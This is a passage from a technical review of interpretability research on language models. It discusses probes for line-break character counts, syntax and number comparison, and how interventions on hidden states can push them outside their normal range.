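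The fall in R² is also not comparable with the falls in accuracy, because accuracy, unlike R², cannot go below 0. If the probe had read the other token's value, and the two values came independently from the same distribution, R² would have fallen to about −1. The expected R² is somewhat lower here because the two tokens always had different values. An R² of −7.73 suggests that the replacement values were unusually far from the originals or that the probe's predictions fell outside the scale. Bassi and Tomar write that the drop was more than 28 times the random one in every case, but their figures for orders of magnitude in Qwen3 are 22.2 and 3.10, a ratio of about 7.

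Bracket depth is the least convincing case. The best probes reached 99% accuracy on training tokens but only 53% to 57% on test tokens. More than 90% of the variation between the averages for each depth lies along one direction, which Bassi and Tomar take as a sign of a one-dimensional path. But in one layer of the smaller Gemma model, the averages for depths 2 to 10 have nearly the same direction, and only depth 0 clearly differs. The main direction of variation may therefore mostly separate "no open brackets" from "some open brackets", the same distinction the Shuffle models need.

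### Characters since the last line break

There is good evidence that a large language model uses one count, the number of characters since the last line break. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in text wrapped at a fixed width. The model has to work out whether the next word still fits, although it receives tokens rather than characters. The researchers wrapped the same prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters and probed for this count.

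A linear regression on the hidden states after layer 1 reached an R² of 0.985, and a logistic regression with 150 classes had an RMSE of 5 characters. If counts are spread evenly up to each width, the linear regression's R² corresponds to an RMSE of about 4 characters. With normally distributed errors and an RMSE of 4 or 5 characters, only 8% to 10% of predictions would round to the exact count.

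Gurnee and colleagues also averaged the hidden states for each count. The 150 averages form a twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95% of their variance. They argue that a straight line would be inefficient because keeping 150 points well separated on it would require a very wide range of vector lengths.

A spiral staircase illustrates how such a curve affects the two kinds of probe. Suppose each count from 1 to 150 is a step, 1 unit higher than the previous one and 3 units further around the axis, with 20 steps to a full turn. Suppose also that the hidden states scatter around their step with a standard deviation of 1 unit in every direction. A linear regression needs a direction along which the count rises steadily, and the only good one is vertical, where neighbouring steps are 1 unit apart. A classifier has separate weights for each step, so it can use the full distance between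 neighbours, √(1² + 3²) ≈ 3.2 units.

| Score | Regression | Classifier | Classifier that is a full turn off in 1% of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy after rounding | 38% | 89% | 88% |
| MSE | 1.0 | 0.1 | 4.1 |

The regression has an R² of 0.9995 but predicts the exact step little more than a third of the time. In the last column, the classifier occasionally picks the step directly above or below the right one. Each such miss is off by 20 and adds 400 to the squared error, so the classifier has a higher MSE than the regression despite being much more accurate. Such misses are plausible in the real model, because Gurnee and colleagues found that each class's response falls with distance from its own count and then rises again slightly further away.

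Several experiments tested whether the model uses the curve. Removing the curve's main directions from one early layer made the model's predictions much worse only where the next token was a line break. A second experiment used a prompt whose last line had 42 characters and replaced the average hidden state for that count with the average for another count. Changing only the six dimensions of the curve was enough to alter whether the model predicted a line break.

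The third test changed the text instead of the hidden states. Some of the attention heads involved in counting attend to the last line break, but they also respond to the characters "@@", which mark positions in records of code changes. Inserting "@@" into the prompt without changing the line's length disrupted the prediction of a line break, which originally had a probability of 0.79. Most of the 180 character pairs tested had only a moderate effect.

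In *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, researchers at T-Tech repeated the probing in open models but not the interventions. They wrapped 1,000 documents at 150 characters. The table adds the typical error that each R² implies if counts are spread evenly from 1 to 150.

| Model | Best R² | Implied RMSE, characters | Line breaks predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.868 | 16 | 77.9% |
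| Qwen3 8B | 0.852 | 17 | 62.5% |
| Pythia 160M | 0.744 | 22 | 36.1% |
| Pythia 410M | 0.724 | 23 | 63.8% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.491 | 31 | 63.9–75.1% (all Gemma 3 sizes) |
| GPT-2 | 0.363 | 35 | 12.3–19.7% (all GPT-2 sizes) |

The smaller Pythia model has a slightly higher R² than the larger one but predicts far fewer line breaks. Gemma 3 4B has a low R² but predicts most of them. Its linear probe has an error of 31 characters, which is several words and too much to place a line break reliably, so the probe probably misses much of what the model encodes. A classifier trained on the same hidden states would be a good check.

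The last column counts only positions where a break belongs, so it does not penalize a model for predicting breaks too often. All the lines also have the same width, so a probe for characters since the last break cannot be distinguished from one for characters remaining. Gurnee and colleagues varied the width and report that their early probes failed partly because those probes targeted a mixture of such quantities.

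### Syntax probes and grammar tests

For line breaks, researchers can say exactly which predictions need the count, which is unusual. For syntax, they have mostly compared probe scores with general tests of grammar. Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) did this in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* for 32 open models with up to 8 billion parameters. Their main probe was the version of Hewitt and Manning's structural probe that predicts the number of links between each pair of words in the dependency tree. They built a tree from the predicted distances and measured the share of true links it contained.

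The grammar test was BLiMP, a benchmark with 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs. Only one sentence in each pair is grammatical, and a model passes if it gives that sentence the higher probability. The researchers also trained a control probe to predict how similar two words are in older word vectors that ignore context.

Across the 32 models, the structural probe's score did not significantly predict BLiMP accuracy (p = 0.12), and the score of a probe that picked each word's head had no relationship with that accuracy. Among the 13 types of grammar in BLiMP, only agreement of words such as "himself" was significantly related to any syntax probe's score. But the control probe significantly predicted performance on irregular word forms, so a single such correlation is weak evidence that syntax is responsible.

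Thirty-two models are too few to support Agarwal and colleagues' conclusion that probing does not predict performance at all. Their regression implies a correlation of about 0.28 for the structural probe, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly −0.08 to 0.57, so a moderate relationship remains possible. The models also come from a few families, so they are not fully independent.

Comparing individual sentences is more informative. For four difficult sets, the researchers checked whether the probe found the link that matters, such as the one between a subject and its verb. In three of the four sets, the probe and the model disagreed (one was right and the other wrong) on 40% to 60% of sentences for most models. Different success rates can explain part of this disagreement. If a probe finds 90% of the links and a model gets 50% of the pairs right, they must disagree on at least 40% of sentences.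 A correlation within each set would separate how closely the two are related from the difference in difficulty.

In another comparison, the researchers tested whether the probe recovered better trees for sentences whose pairs the model got right. Only 8 of the 67 sets showed a significant difference in at least five models. A good overall score for tree distance is therefore weak evidence of which sentences a model will handle correctly.

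### Ranking two numbers

Probes can also be much more accurate than the models they are trained on. Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026), in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, asked models which of two numbers, such as 5.7 × 10² and 580, is larger when one is in scientific notation. They trained a logistic regression on the hidden state at the end of the question, using 8,000 comparisons, and tested it on 1,600 others. The models themselves were given one worked example. The last column shows their accuracy after fine-tuning on the same training data.

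| Model | Probe | Model's answer | Answer after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama 8B | 95.6% | 57.8% | 86.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | 97.4% | 64.2% | 84.1% |
| Llama 2 7B | 98.4% | 50.8% | 94.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94.8% | 55.1% | 96.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 96.4% | 50.0% | 95.7% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 93.5% | 53.4% | 87.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 98.9% | 70.0% | 96.2% |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy. Llama 2 and Mistral almost always answered with the second number, as in the worked example. Reversing the order in the example made Llama 2 switch to the first number. Adding more examples improved every model's accuracy.

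As with the summary ratings, the comparison favours the probe, which learned from labelled examples. Fine-tuning let the models learn from such examples too, and closed about 88% of the average gap. It also changed the models, so it does not show that the original models used the information. But it suggests that much of the gap reflects unfamiliarity with the task rather than a lasting inability to use what the hidden states contain.

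The same study shows that a probe can have a high R² and still fail at a specific decision. Linear probes predicted the logarithm of each number with an R² above 0.998, but when two numbers differed by less than about 15%, comparing their predicted values did no better than guessing. The classifier that predicted the ranking directly was much more accurate on close pairs for four of the seven models, probably because those models had already computed the comparison. In the other three, the classifier may have computed part of the comparison itself by subtracting one magnitude from the other.

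Yuchi and colleagues also fine-tuned the models after adding the probe's loss to the usual one. Average accuracy rose from 91.6% to 94.8%, although Llama 3.1 did slightly worse. They interpret this as causal evidence that better internal representations improve the answers. But the extra loss also gives the model a second training signal for the same labels, and they acknowledge that they never intervened on the hidden states while the model was answering.

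### Interventions outside the normal range

Changing the hidden states may produce a combination of values that never occurs in normal use. The model's output then shows how it processes unusual input, which may differ from how it normally works. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of hidden states that fill a disc of radius r. Combining the first coordinate of the point (r, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, r) gives (r, r), which is about 1.41r from the centre and therefore outside the disc, even though both original points were in it.

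They found such departures in three common kinds of intervention on real models. Some are harmless because the directions involved don't affect the later layers. Others activate normally inactive parts of the network and can even produce the answer the researcher expected.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, measured how often interventions produce the right answer through the wrong mechanism. They added hidden pathways to four language models and kept these pathways inactive on every test prompt. They then disabled the pathways to find which interventions had depended on them. Methods that search for a direction whose replacement produces the desired answer had the worst results. In a task about choosing "he" or "she", 81% to 100% of one such method's successes relied mainly on the planted pathways, for three of the four types of pathway. The distance between the changed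 hidden states and normal ones was a poor guide to which successes were genuine.

In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on later units leaving their normal range. In Qwen2.5 7B, about 30% of successful interventions on subject–verb agreement depended on this when the search had to avoid the directions that normally carry the information. Liu and Chen's method is much less reliable when each unit stays within its range and only the combination is abnormal, so the true rates could be higher.

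This objection applies more to some of the earlier experiments than to others. Singh's ablation sets a component to zero, which may not be a normal value for it at any depth. Replacing the component with its average over all strings would be safer. Gurnee and colleagues swapped in averages for real counts, which should stay closer to normal, and their "@@" test did not edit the hidden states.

Scaling up a unit carries more risk, because the scaled values may never occur naturally. *Length Representations in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that multiplying the values of the units most closely related to output length changed how much text the model wrote. This is evidence that these units can influence length. The criterion for success also matters. Zhu and colleagues counted any larger sum as a success, and a crude disturbance can produce a larger sum more easily than one specific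 number.

Even a well-behaved intervention along a probe's direction supports only a limited claim. *How Much is Left?* (2026) trained a linear probe to predict how many tokens a model had yet to write, then steered Llama 3.1 8B along the probe's direction. The paper avoids the word "plan" because its results do not show that the model uses this estimate.

### Uses that a behavioural test misses

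A negative result depends on the choice of test. If Gurnee and colleagues had measured the effect only on ordinary words, removing the character count would have seemed to do almost no damage, because it mainly affected line breaks. Similarly, a model might use tree depth for something that BLiMP does not measure. BLiMP's sentence pairs test specific points of grammar, and few should require the exact depth of a tree.

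A model can also encode a distinction that its probabilities reflect poorly. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* compares probes with BLiMP's usual method of comparing sentence probabilities. Probabilities separated grammatical from ungrammatical sentences better overall, but on some sets of sentences the probes did better in nearly all the models. A low BLiMP score therefore doesn't prove that a model fails to encode the distinction.

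An ablation that has no effect doesn't prove that a property is unused, since the model may also encode the property in other directions. Researchers can check for this by training a new probe after the ablation. If the new probe can still predict the property, the ablation was incomplete. If it can't, and the model's output is unchanged, the property probably doesn't matter for that task.

For tree depth, the main obstacle is finding a prediction that should change when the depth changes by one. The rules of a bracket language specify when the count matters, and the width of a line determines where it has to break, but no comparable rule links the exact depth of an English sentence to the next word.
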